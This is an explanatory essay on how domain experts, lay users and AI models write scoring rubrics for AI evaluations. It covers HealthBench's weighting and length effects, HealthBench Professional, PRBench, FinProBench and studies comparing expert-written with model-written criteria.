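Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, breaks the criteria down by what they test. Completeness accounts for 39%, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. The conversations are also sorted by theme, with about 22% on adapting to local health systems and resources and 9.6% (482 conversations) on recognising emergencies. Anyone mainly interested in triage would learn more from the score for those 482 than from the total.

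An automated grader, originally GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It does this for each criterion in turn. The score is then

score for one conversation = points for all the criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points available.

A reply scores 1 if it does everything the physicians wanted and nothing they objected to. It can score below 0 if its penalties outweigh the points it earns. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, or 0 if that average is negative.

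Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but 34 consensus criteria describe behaviour that matters in many, such as referring emergencies or asking for missing information. These form a separate test, HealthBench Consensus, which has 3,671 conversations and includes only criteria that at least two physicians had validated. OpenAI also asked physicians whether particular replies met these criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) calculate in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

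Even the consensus criteria contain a lot of judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas counted 74 requirements in them and had three AI models classify each as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, 70% were normative, meaning they concern what a good reply should do rather than a fact someone could look up. The models agreed only moderately, so the percentage is rough, but it suggests that a yes-or-no format doesn't make a criterion objective.

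### How the weights decide which reply wins

Most of the clinical judgement enters the score through the points. Here is a rubric a doctor might write for the baby with a fever, with two possible replies. Doctors advise against ibuprofen for babies this young.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs to see a doctor urgently | +10 | met | met |
| Lists warning signs, such as poor feeding or drowsiness | +7 | met | not met |
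| Explains which tests the hospital may do | +3 | not met | not met |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 9/20 = 0.45 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

Reply A is more informative but includes a piece of dangerous advice, and it narrowly loses to Reply B. If the doctor had given the ibuprofen criterion −4 points, Reply A would score 13/20, or 0.65, and would easily beat Reply B, even though both replies and the grader's verdict on every criterion would be the same.

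The order reverses at −7 because Reply A gains 7 points by listing the warning signs. So the rubric contains an exchange rate for how much useful information makes up for one piece of harmful advice, much like the threshold probability in net benefit. A surgeon who proposes a 10% threshold knows that they are accepting nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, but a doctor who writes −8 next to a criterion may be thinking only that the advice is quite bad, not about how much useful information would offset it.

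How much a penalty lowers the score also depends on the rest of the rubric. Recommending ibuprofen takes 0.40 off the score here because the positive points add up to 20. In a rubric with 80 positive points, the same 8-point penalty would take off only 0.10. In an average over 5,000 conversations, a single loss of 0.40 lowers the final score by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A hospital worried about rare but dangerous replies therefore can't rely on the average, however well the doctors chose the weights. It needs to know how often the model triggered the most serious penalties.

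### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's own results show how quickly models improved on the benchmark. HealthBench Hard is a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations.

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o's 0.0% is probably a negative average that the scoring rule turned into 0. In the last column, GPT-4o already met most of the criteria that several physicians agreed on. GPT-5 improved on it by only 7 percentage points on these, compared with 35 on the full benchmark, so most of the measured progress was on criteria that physicians had written for individual conversations.

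These figures are now only of historical interest. *InclusionMed* (November 2026) tested eight current models on HealthBench and then left it out of its index of medical benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-6 Astra to much smaller ones, but the standard deviation of their scores was at most 4 points. HealthBench did not meet the project's separate test for saturation, which requires the three best models all to score at least 85%, so the scores seem to have clustered below the maximum. One possible explanation is that many of the remaining points depend on the preferences of individual physicians, which a model cannot guess.

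Comparing HealthBench scores from different sources is also risky, because they may come from different graders. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o mini as its default grader. In its run on 250 of the conversations, o3 scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's results, a gap of more than four standard errors. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's results.

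### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI published a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026, together with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Unlike the original, which also covers patients, the new benchmark covers only clinicians' work. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists three areas: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and the scoring involved several levels of physician review. Each of the 525 cases has its own rubric, and the benchmark adjusts scores for reply length.

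At launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 on its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians' own answers scored 43.7. The Decoder notes that OpenAI built the benchmark, and that nobody can tell how much of the 11-point gain comes from the product rather than from the way the benchmark works.

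The InclusionMed Collaboration has since tested newer models. It reports scores by type of task for the ten models that did best across its whole index:

| Type of task | Median score | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3–82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 47.6–64.6 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 38.5–63.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9–63.6 |
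| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0–62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6–56.3 |

Unlike its predecessor, this benchmark still separates models, most of all on safety and ethics. The scores for patient communication and calculation are rough because they are based on at most 32 and 34 tasks, respectively. When grouped by criterion instead of task, scores were lowest for gathering information and asking for clarification, where the models typically earned about two thirds of the points. This fits the earlier finding that models do badly when patients leave out important facts.

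OpenAI's models do particularly well on OpenAI's benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of the ten in all six medical specialties that the InclusionMed Collaboration names. On PhysicianBench, where models work with electronic health records, it completed 46% of the cases, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.1. The contrast between these results may reflect a real difference in skill, because answering a doctor's question is different from carrying out a task in a records system. But OpenAI also uses physicians' feedback to improve its models, and a developer has an advantage, even without cheating, when its doctors help to define both the training and the test.

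### Rubrics for lawyers, bankers and teachers

In HealthBench, experts write the criteria for each conversation from scratch. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which covers law and finance, also has experts write the criteria but gives them much stricter rules. In ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), AI models write the first draft and experts revise it. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the criteria from documents that financial professionals wrote for their jobs.

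| | PRBench | XpertBench | FinProBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Law and finance | Seven, including education, law and healthcare | Finance |
| Tasks | 1,100 | 1,346 | 20 |
| Criteria per task | 10–30 | Mostly 15–40 | 38–49 |
| Weights | −10 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1, 2, 3 or 5, with a minus sign for serious failures |
| Review | A second expert edits, and an independent expert judges the result | At least one other expert reviews, and senior experts check about 30% of tasks | Automated checks and AI graders |

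PRBench has 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. All the lawyers had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote the kind of questions that they or their clients would ask. About 30% of the tasks are multi-turn conversations. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction. Jurisdiction matters because a criterion about the right procedure may be correct in Texas but wrong in Ontario.

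Each criterion has to test one thing, have a clear yes-or-no answer and include all the information a grader needs. "Cites the correct limitation period" fails the last requirement because it doesn't state the period. The criteria must not overlap, and together they should cover everything a perfect answer would contain. Criteria with negative weights can penalise irrelevant content as well as harmful content. For example, one penalises an answer for discussing a section of the US tax code unrelated to the question.

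At the end, an independent expert reviewed each criterion and marked 93.9% of them as valid. If that rate holds throughout, the average task has about one criterion that another professional would reject. This is a good result, but accepting a colleague's criterion is easier than coming up with the same one. The figure doesn't show that two lawyers would write similar rubrics for the same question, or that they would notice what a rubric leaves out.

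XpertBench saves experts some of the writing. An expert contributes a task from their own work and a reference answer, and Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from them. The expert, or a colleague in the same field, then writes the detailed criteria and labels each one essential, important or optional before giving it a weight. A reviewer checks the facts, wording and weights line by line, and sends back whatever falls short. The obvious danger is that a plausible draft will anchor the expert, who will correct its mistakes but may not think of criteria the model left out.

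*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 65 open questions in AI research, divides the work differently. A model extracts important insights from discussion records, papers and other background material. Researchers check and add to these insights, then write and weight the criteria themselves. They still see the model's selection first, but they are probably freer to disagree with it because it consists of source material rather than finished criteria.

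XpertBench's weights run only from 1 to 10, so penalties have to be reworded as points for avoiding a mistake. In the example of the baby with a fever, "recommends ibuprofen" at −8 would become "does not recommend ibuprofen" at +8. The total available would rise to 28, and the scores would become 17/28 (0.61) for Reply A and 18/28 (0.64) for Reply B. The order is the same, but a reply that said only "I'm sorry to hear that" would now score 8/28 (0.29) for not recommending ibuprofen, even though it gave no advice at all. PRBench's alternative scoring method, which its developers use to compare models by category, has the same effect because it rescales each score so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1.

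### Criteria from real documents

FinProBench starts from the idea that professionals follow standards they rarely write down. For example, stock analysts at investment banks always include a section on risks in their reports, even if nobody asks for one. An expert who takes this section for granted may forget to require it in a rubric.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud collected 1,723 public documents from 57 financial occupations in China. They required at least 20 documents per occupation, from at least three institutions, and excluded papers by academics and rules by regulators because neither group does the job in question. An AI model then described each document's structure, depth of analysis and professional conventions. The researchers kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents and turned them into criteria. About 65% of a task's criteria come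 from this shared list, and the rest are specific to the task.

They tested the method by extracting standards from documents they had set aside and measuring how many of these the rubrics covered. For comparison, they had a model write the same number of criteria from the task description alone. In 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet, the two methods covered almost the same share of the standards, at 90.7% and 89.2%. In the 27 more specialised occupations, which rely on formats such as regulatory filings or internal reports, the rubrics from real documents covered 99.1% and those from task descriptions covered 78.0%. A developer writing rubrics for ordinary research reports may therefore gain little from collecting documents, but for specialised work the documents seem well worth collecting.

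Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no independent practitioners checked the results, which is a large limitation of this evidence. High coverage shows that the rubrics match what other documents of the same type contain, but not that those features make a document good. Something that appears in 60% of analysts' reports could be a mark of quality or boilerplate that legal departments require, and an experienced analyst could tell which.

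The scores also give some reason to doubt the rubrics. Wang and colleagues used them to compare the professionals' own documents with the work of three AI agents, excluding criteria derived from the document being scored. The professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the agents between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. Either the agents' work was nearly as good, or the rubrics measure the form of a professional document better than its substance. Twenty tasks are too few to tell, and nobody asked bankers which documents they would prefer to receive.

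### Arbitrary weights and double counting

PRBench has the most careful procedure for setting weights. Before choosing a number, the expert picks one of six levels, which run from "critically important" (8 to 10) to "critically detrimental" (−8 to −10). Each level has a definition. For example, a critically detrimental error makes the answer fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical, while a detrimental one (−4 to −7) leaves it generally valid. This is better than asking only for a number between −10 and 10, because experts can argue more productively about whether bad advice makes an answer invalid than about whether it deserves −6 or −8.

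Even with these levels, two doctors can classify every criterion the same way and still disagree about which reply is better. Suppose both consider listing the warning signs "important" (4 to 7) and recommending ibuprofen "detrimental". If one assigns +7 and −5, the informative but dangerous Reply A beats Reply B by two points. If the other assigns +4 and −5, Reply A loses by one point.

Evaluators could test how much this matters by varying the weights within each level and checking whether the ranking of models changes. Over thousands of conversations, many of these differences would probably cancel out, unless doctors as a group tended to set penalties too low, or one model often gave short, safe replies and another gave long ones with occasional mistakes. The weights can also look odd to an outsider. For example, a sample rubric in the Inspect Evals documentation gives 6 points for addressing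 a diabetic patient's fear of needles and 4 for telling the patient to consult a professional about insulin doses.

Overlapping criteria change the weights without anyone deciding to. Suppose the doctor adds "tells the parent not to wait and see", worth +6, to the rubric for the baby. Any reply that says the baby needs to see a doctor urgently will almost certainly meet this criterion, so the same advice now earns 16 points instead of 10. Both replies score higher, at 0.58 and 0.62, and the ibuprofen penalty lowers a score by 0.31 instead of 0.40.

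PRBench forbids criteria that repeat each other, and Wang and colleagues look for such repetition by checking whether criteria are correlated in trial runs. Correlation alone can't show that two criteria are redundant, because good models may simply meet both. For example, "recognises the emergency" and "gives the right drug dose" could be highly correlated and still test separate skills. A doctor can see that immediately, and can also tell when two criteria with quite different wording test the same thing in practice.

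The opposite mistake is to pack several requirements into one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found 74 requirements in HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which suggests that this is common even in an atomic rubric. A reply that meets two of a criterion's three requirements gets either full credit or none, depending on how strictly the grader reads the criterion.

### Rewards for length

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, and it loses points only if someone wrote a penalty for what it adds. This is a particular risk in HealthBench, where completeness is the largest category. In the example of the baby, a third reply could list the warning signs, explain the hospital tests and also recommend ibuprofen. It would score (10 + 7 + 3 − 8)/20 = 0.60 and beat the short, safe reply, even with the full penalty. A frightened parent might also have to read several paragraphs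 before learning that the baby needs urgent care.

A model doesn't need to write long answers to score well. On PRBench's finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models, though its answers were much shorter. Some models wrote nearly twice as much as the top-scoring one. Akyürek and colleagues report answer lengths next to the scores, so readers can take both into account.

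HealthBench Professional goes further and builds the length adjustment into the score, and this seems to affect which model ranks first. According to the InclusionMed Collaboration, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 84.2% of the completeness points and 77.4% of the accuracy points before the adjustment, compared with 73.9% and 75.6% for GPT-6 Astra. After the adjustment, GPT-6 Astra led in all six named specialties. The two calculations also weight the criteria differently, so length may not explain the whole reversal.

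The adjustment is itself a judgement about value. A doctor between appointments may want three sentences, while one planning treatment for a patient with four chronic diseases may want two pages. A single rule for all 525 cases can't reflect this. The experts could instead write criteria about length for each case, such as "gives the main recommendation in the first two sentences", but this takes more of their time.

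### The cost of expert criteria

Expert time is the main expense. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that their feedback is turned into rubrics and other evaluation criteria. Few hospitals or regulators could pay for anything similar. Grading also costs money, since a full run of HealthBench requires nearly 50,000 separate verdicts for each model, but unlike doctors' fees, that cost falls as AI gets cheaper.

 

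Wang and colleagues report that FinProBench's method cuts the time needed to make a rubric from about four hours per task to 35 minutes. Both times are estimates, and they exclude collecting at least 20 documents for each occupation. The saving comes from reusing an occupation's shared criteria across tasks, but the 20 published tasks cover 20 different occupations, so none of them yet reuses another's criteria. A bank that needs 50 tasks for credit analysts could save much more time than a regulator that needs one task in each of 50 professions.

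Rubrics also become less useful over time. HealthBench took 262 physicians to build, and about 18 months after its release it could no longer separate the leading models from much smaller ones. Its criteria may still be medically sound, and a hospital could use them to check that a new model is no worse than its predecessor. But a buyer choosing between current models needs new cases, with criteria written by experts.

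## How experts' criteria compare with those of lay users and AI models

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a clinician's rubric at about $29.50 and the cost of one from OpenAI's o3 model at about $0.02. Paying more for experts makes sense only if their criteria differ from those of lay users and models, and lead to better judgements about AI systems. The evidence that the criteria differ is fairly clear, but the evidence that they improve judgements is mixed.

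### Dietitians, teachers, lay users and models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had three groups write criteria for the same requests. The experts were five registered dietitians, with an average of twelve years' experience, and five mathematics teachers, with an average of eight. The ten lay users were five people who had received professional nutrition advice and five who had received help from a tutor or teaching assistant. The third group was five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

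Each field had three scenarios. In nutrition, one person asks whether a sugary cereal suits someone trying to control their blood sugar, a woman with Crohn's disease asks what to eat, and a man asks which diets would help him lose weight. In mathematics, students ask for a hint on an equation, feedback on a wrong solution, and an explanation of the quadratic formula. Participants spent about 10 minutes per scenario writing criteria from the request alone. They then read three AI replies and spent about 15 minutes revising and adding to their criteria. The models did the same from a short prompt.

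| Scenario | Expert's criterion | Lay user's criterion | Model's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommends cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for fibre and for protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Includes a detailed assessment of the added sugars and their potential impact |
| Weight loss | Does not include specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
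| Hint on an equation | Offers other approaches, such as finding a common denominator straight away | Goes through the steps from the beginning and shows the student where they are | Gives guidance without solving the whole problem |

On a US food label, 20% of the daily value for added sugar is 10 grams. A reply that discusses sugar at length and then recommends a cereal with 15 grams would meet the model's criterion and fail the dietitian's. The model's criterion on weight loss has a similar weakness, because the grader has to decide which diets are harmful. If the grader is another AI model, no expert makes that decision at any point.

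Before seeing any replies, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking the person follow-up questions. The models wrote none, either before or after seeing replies. This is a serious omission, because members of the public often left important facts out of their first message in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, and a rubric without such a criterion can't penalise a model that never asks for them.

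The models' lists were worse than the experts' in only some respects. Before seeing replies, the models wrote as many criteria about diet safety as the dietitians did (1.2 on average) and about three times as many about mathematical accuracy as the teachers did.

An expert's criterion can also be specific and still address the wrong mistake. In the feedback scenario, two cars set off towards each other from cities 120 miles apart, at 40 and 60 miles per hour. The student writes 40t = 60t and gets t = 2/3. One teacher's criterion requires the reply to tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted. But subtracting gives t = 0, which would mean the cars meet before they move. The real mistake is the equation, which should be 40t + 60t = 120, so that the cars meet after 1.2 hours. The teacher may have covered this in another criterion, but a reply could meet this one and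 leave the student as confused as before. This is a good argument for having a second expert check every rubric.

Twenty people in two fields are too few to establish how experts in general write criteria. The models date from 2024 and were prompted for one-sentence true-or-false statements with no further guidance, whereas an interviewer asked the human participants what specific information a reply should include. Some of the models' vagueness may therefore come from the prompt. The experiment is decent evidence that experts write different criteria, but nobody used the criteria to score anything, so it leaves open whether the experts' criteria are better at identifying the AI system that would help people to eat well or learn algebra.

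### How criteria change after people see outputs

People often change their criteria after seeing real outputs. Szymanski and colleagues call this criteria drift, a term from earlier work by Shankar and colleagues.

Some of the drift was a response to the model's mistakes. The dietitian who had ruled out ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting also ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading a reply that recommended them. Hardly anyone could list every bad diet in advance, so experts probably need to see some outputs to write a complete rubric.

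In other cases, participants based criteria on features they liked in the replies. Before reading the replies, the dietitians had no criteria about visual layout or ease of understanding. Afterwards, they each wrote an average of 1.4 about layout and 4.2 about ease of understanding. One reply began by calling the cereal a poor choice, and a dietitian then added that replies should give this verdict right away. All three groups converged in this way on features already in the replies. These may be good features, but a criterion modelled on one system's reply gives that system an advantage over the others.

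The models' new criteria mostly described what the replies contained and did not address what was missing or wrong. Such a criterion can reward an error in the reply or contradict an expert's criterion. For example, the student with the equation had asked for hints without the answer, and a teacher added a criterion that the reply should stop after the first step. A model added one that the reply should break down the next steps, which would reward a tutor who ignored the student's request.

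Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the drift is real improvement and how much is overfitting, where criteria become too closely tied to a few particular outputs. Annotators for Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *RubricBench* (2026), a general test of how well AI judges use rubrics, wrote their criteria without seeing any responses, whereas Shah and colleagues had clinicians compare three to five outputs and pick the best and worst before writing anything. An evaluator could get some of the benefit of both approaches by recording which criteria were written before experts saw outputs and which after, and checking whether the later ones change the ranking of systems that the experts had not seen.

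Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow instead:

- Experts write detailed criteria from the task alone.
- Models, also working without outputs, add basic checks that a reply does what the user asked. They also help people to turn vague wishes into checkable statements.
- Lay users contribute once there are outputs to read, during usability tests that the developer would run anyway.
- If the budget allows, experts return to mark errors and omissions in the outputs, which takes more thought than giving quick scores.

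The order is sensible, but nobody has tested whether it produces better evaluations. The workflow also mostly limits lay users to commenting on clarity, format and tone, the subjects that ten people happened to emphasise in this experiment. Patients may also have something to contribute on which outcomes matter.

### Tests of expert-written and model-written rubrics

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and put the rubrics to work. They reached nearly opposite conclusions.

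Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already chosen the better response. The requests cover chat, coding, science, safety and following instructions. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer merged their criteria into one rubric. AI judges then tried to pick the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human-written one. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

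| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

All seven models tested were 22 to 28 points more accurate as judges when they used the human rubrics instead of their own. The difference was largest on safety, where judges were right about 90% of the time with human rubrics and at most 39% with model-written ones. Generating more rubrics did not help the models. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many it generated, but reached 75% with two randomly chosen human criteria and 85% with eight.

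One request in the benchmark asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing interest rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards a response that assumed 3% and penalises the one that asked for the rate. Newer models made the same omission here as earlier models did in the nutrition scenarios.

Still, the gap is probably exaggerated, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately selected difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse response was longer or better formatted, or in which AI judges had made reasoning errors. The requests are also mostly general, so the results show that careful people have an advantage over models but give little evidence of what a doctor or lawyer would add.

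Shah and colleagues studied clinicians in a test of Hyperscribe, software that turns a recorded appointment into entries in the patient's medical record. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians wrote separate rubrics and o3 wrote a third. An automated grader then used each rubric to rank ten of the software's notes, and the researchers repeated this for seven versions of the software.

They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and, if there are no ties,

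tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 45.

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. At 0.45, the rankings put about 33 of the 45 pairs in the same order.

| Software versions | Two clinicians' rubrics (median tau) | A clinician's and o3's (median tau) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| 5–7 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

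In the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. This is partly because the notes had improved. Median scores rose from about 84% to 95%, and rankings are harder to agree on when nearly all the notes are good. Shah and colleagues attribute the rest to improvement in the model's rubrics, which is doubtful because o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the researchers appear to have used the same 823 rubrics for all seven versions. The later notes more likely differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to detect. On the earlier, worse notes, where an evaluation is most needed to find problems, the clinicians agreed with each other clearly better than with o3.

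The company that sells Hyperscribe funded the work and employs or contracts four of the researchers. The rubrics measure only whether a note faithfully records the appointment, not whether the doctor's decisions were good.

That last restriction may help explain why the two studies disagree. A model can find most of what a good note should contain in the transcript. A good reply to the savings question depends on a fact missing from the request, and a good reply about the cereal depends on a threshold that the person asking doesn't know. FinProBench's results are consistent with this explanation, since its rubrics from real documents clearly beat a model's only in specialised occupations. If this explanation is right, a hospital could let a model draft most of the criteria for testing summaries, but should pay clinicians to write those for medical advice.

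Experts' earlier rubrics can also help models write better ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench. Rubrics that a model wrote without examples shared little wording with the physicians' and were only moderately similar in meaning. They were more similar when the model could first look up physicians' rubrics for related conversations. Experts may therefore need to write fewer rubrics as the stock of old ones grows, although criteria copied from old rubrics will not reflect later changes in medical practice.

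### Expert judgement that criteria miss

Experts can also fail to put their own judgement into a rubric. In Shah and colleagues' project, a clinician's rubric passed validation only if the automated grader, over three runs, always scored the note the clinician had chosen as best above the one chosen as worst. Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed. A rubric that failed this test had missed something important in its writer's judgement, though some of the failures may have been early drafts, and a few pairs of notes were probably too similar to separate.

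In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced AI answers to 30 real legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored some answers with rubrics and compared others in pairs. The order from the paired comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores.

The 0.908 depends on pooling about 50 comparisons per task, since the lawyers chose the better answer in only about two thirds of single comparisons. The researchers also set the intended order themselves, and an answer they built to be worse could still be more useful to a client. But the difference between the comparison and rubric results is too large to dismiss. The lawyers could recognise better work when they saw two answers side by side, and the rubrics did not capture what they recognised. AI graders showed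 the same pattern.

Comparing rubrics tests only what experts manage to write down, so it is an incomplete test of their expertise. If a model's rubric does as well as a lawyer's, the model may have matched the lawyer's judgement, or the lawyer may be bad at writing rubrics. Evaluators can guard against badly written rubrics by also asking experts to compare outputs directly, and rejecting any rubric, whoever wrote it, that disagrees with those comparisons too often. This keeps most of what makes rubrics useful, because the rubric still explains the score and the comparisons only check the rubric.

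A rubric can also reward things that experts would not consider the main point. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a comparison in which three Korean language and literature majors scored six student essays and 24 by language models. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points higher on a 100-point scale. Two of the 16 criteria, correct spelling and a suitable register, accounted for 8.19 of those points. All 72 ratings of the models' spelling were the maximum score. Without these two criteria, the models would still lead, but by about 10 points. A teacher who cared mainly about argument would want to know how much spelling and register contributed before concluding that the models write better.

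### Experts whom models outperform

The strongest objection to relying on experts is that models now do parts of an expert's job better than the expert does. If a doctor can't improve a model's answer, it is not obvious why that doctor should define a good one.

For HealthBench, OpenAI had some physicians write their own replies to some of the conversations and others edit replies from models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians working without AI scored lowest, but those given replies from September 2024 models improved them. DAIR.AI Academy's summary of HealthBench reports that physicians could no longer improve replies from the April 2025 models. Those models are more than a year and a half old. On the later HealthBench Professional, Becker's Physician Leadership reports, ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored physicians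 who had unlimited time and internet access. About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for the models.

Diagnosis doesn't depend on a rubric in the same way, because the cases have a known answer. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes an earlier version, explains that the doctor or system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A second model reveals a finding only in response to a specific question, so the test includes the history-taking that exam questions leave out.

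MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. Park Jeong-min (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 reports that physicians without reference materials were right in 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right in 80% and physicians in 47%.

The comparison is not quite fair to doctors. Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian news site InternetUA points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, and neither took part. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. But the AI's lead of 47 percentage points on the hard cases and 33 on the typical ones is large, and it would be unwise to defend the role of experts by assuming that better comparisons will eliminate that lead.

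One conclusion is that experts should stop writing the parts of a rubric that depend on medical knowledge. A doctor can write criteria only for what they know. If a model recommends a test the doctor has never heard of, it gets no credit and may lose points, so its score stops rising once it matches the doctor's knowledge. This will happen more often as models improve, and adding more doctors of the same standard won't prevent it.

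The HealthBench result does not support dropping physicians altogether, however. Models scored higher than physicians on the physicians' own criteria, which is meaningful only if those criteria have some value. OpenAI found that physicians can list the features of a good reply more reliably than they can include them all in one reply. In a newer comparison, OpenAI again had physicians write replies with unlimited time, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with the models' replies.

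HealthBench also measures the worst result among several attempts at the same conversation. For o3, the worst of 16 attempts scored about a third lower than its average. A doctor who can't improve a typical reply may still recognise a dangerous one, and can write criteria for the minimum every reply must meet.

Producing a correct answer and deciding which outcomes matter are different tasks. Even if a model estimates a patient's risk of cancer better than any doctor, someone still has to decide how many people without cancer a health service should refer to find one who has it. Microsoft's test scores systems on the cost of the tests they order as well as on accuracy, and somebody had to decide that cost should count. MAI-DxO can look for the cheapest route to a diagnosis, but its 83% score doesn't qualify it to decide how much money should be spent to avoid a missed diagnosis.

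Experts don't automatically have that standing either. In the bowel scan experiment by Boone and colleagues, patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms as professionals did in exchange for finding one more cancer. Medical training doesn't make the professionals' figure right, and patients have to live with the result. For publicly funded care, a body such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence arguably has a better claim than either group, because it also has to consider the people who would wait longer.

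The two tasks are hard to separate in practice, which is the best reason to keep experts involved in both. The criterion "Says the baby needs to see a doctor urgently" combines a fact about the risk of infection with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. To make that judgement well, parents need someone to explain what happens at the hospital, how often the visit turns out to be unnecessary and what a missed infection does to a baby. Doctors know this from practice. A model may know it too, and could perhaps explain it more clearly, but a developer that used its own model to explain the trade-off would let the system under test influence the standard for judging it.

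For now, models could reasonably propose factual criteria and experts could check them against guidelines and evidence, learning from the model where it is right. Patients, professionals and public bodies would decide how much each criterion counts and what error rates are acceptable. The share of the work that needs an expert will probably shrink, perhaps quickly for factual criteria. Microsoft is starting a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Before the researchers can report whether the system helps, they have to choose whether to count correct diagnoses, deaths, unnecessary tests or days in hospital, and how to weigh these measures if they conflict.

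## How expert participation is organised

Evaluators who want expert judgement have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and what happens when experts and developers disagree. Researchers who want a whole field to accept a standard often run a Delphi process. Developers of a particular system may invite a few experts to workshops, and companies that need thousands of criteria hire professionals through paid networks. Experts have much more influence over the result in some of these arrangements than in others.

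### A Delphi process

A Delphi process largely replaces meetings with rounds of questionnaires. Each expert answers alone, sees how the panel answered overall, and answers again. The rounds continue until enough experts agree. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that the method is meant to let panellists choose freely and to stop dominant members from swaying the rest. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), on testing robots that remove blood clots from the brain, used three anonymous rounds to give everyone the same chance to change their mind.

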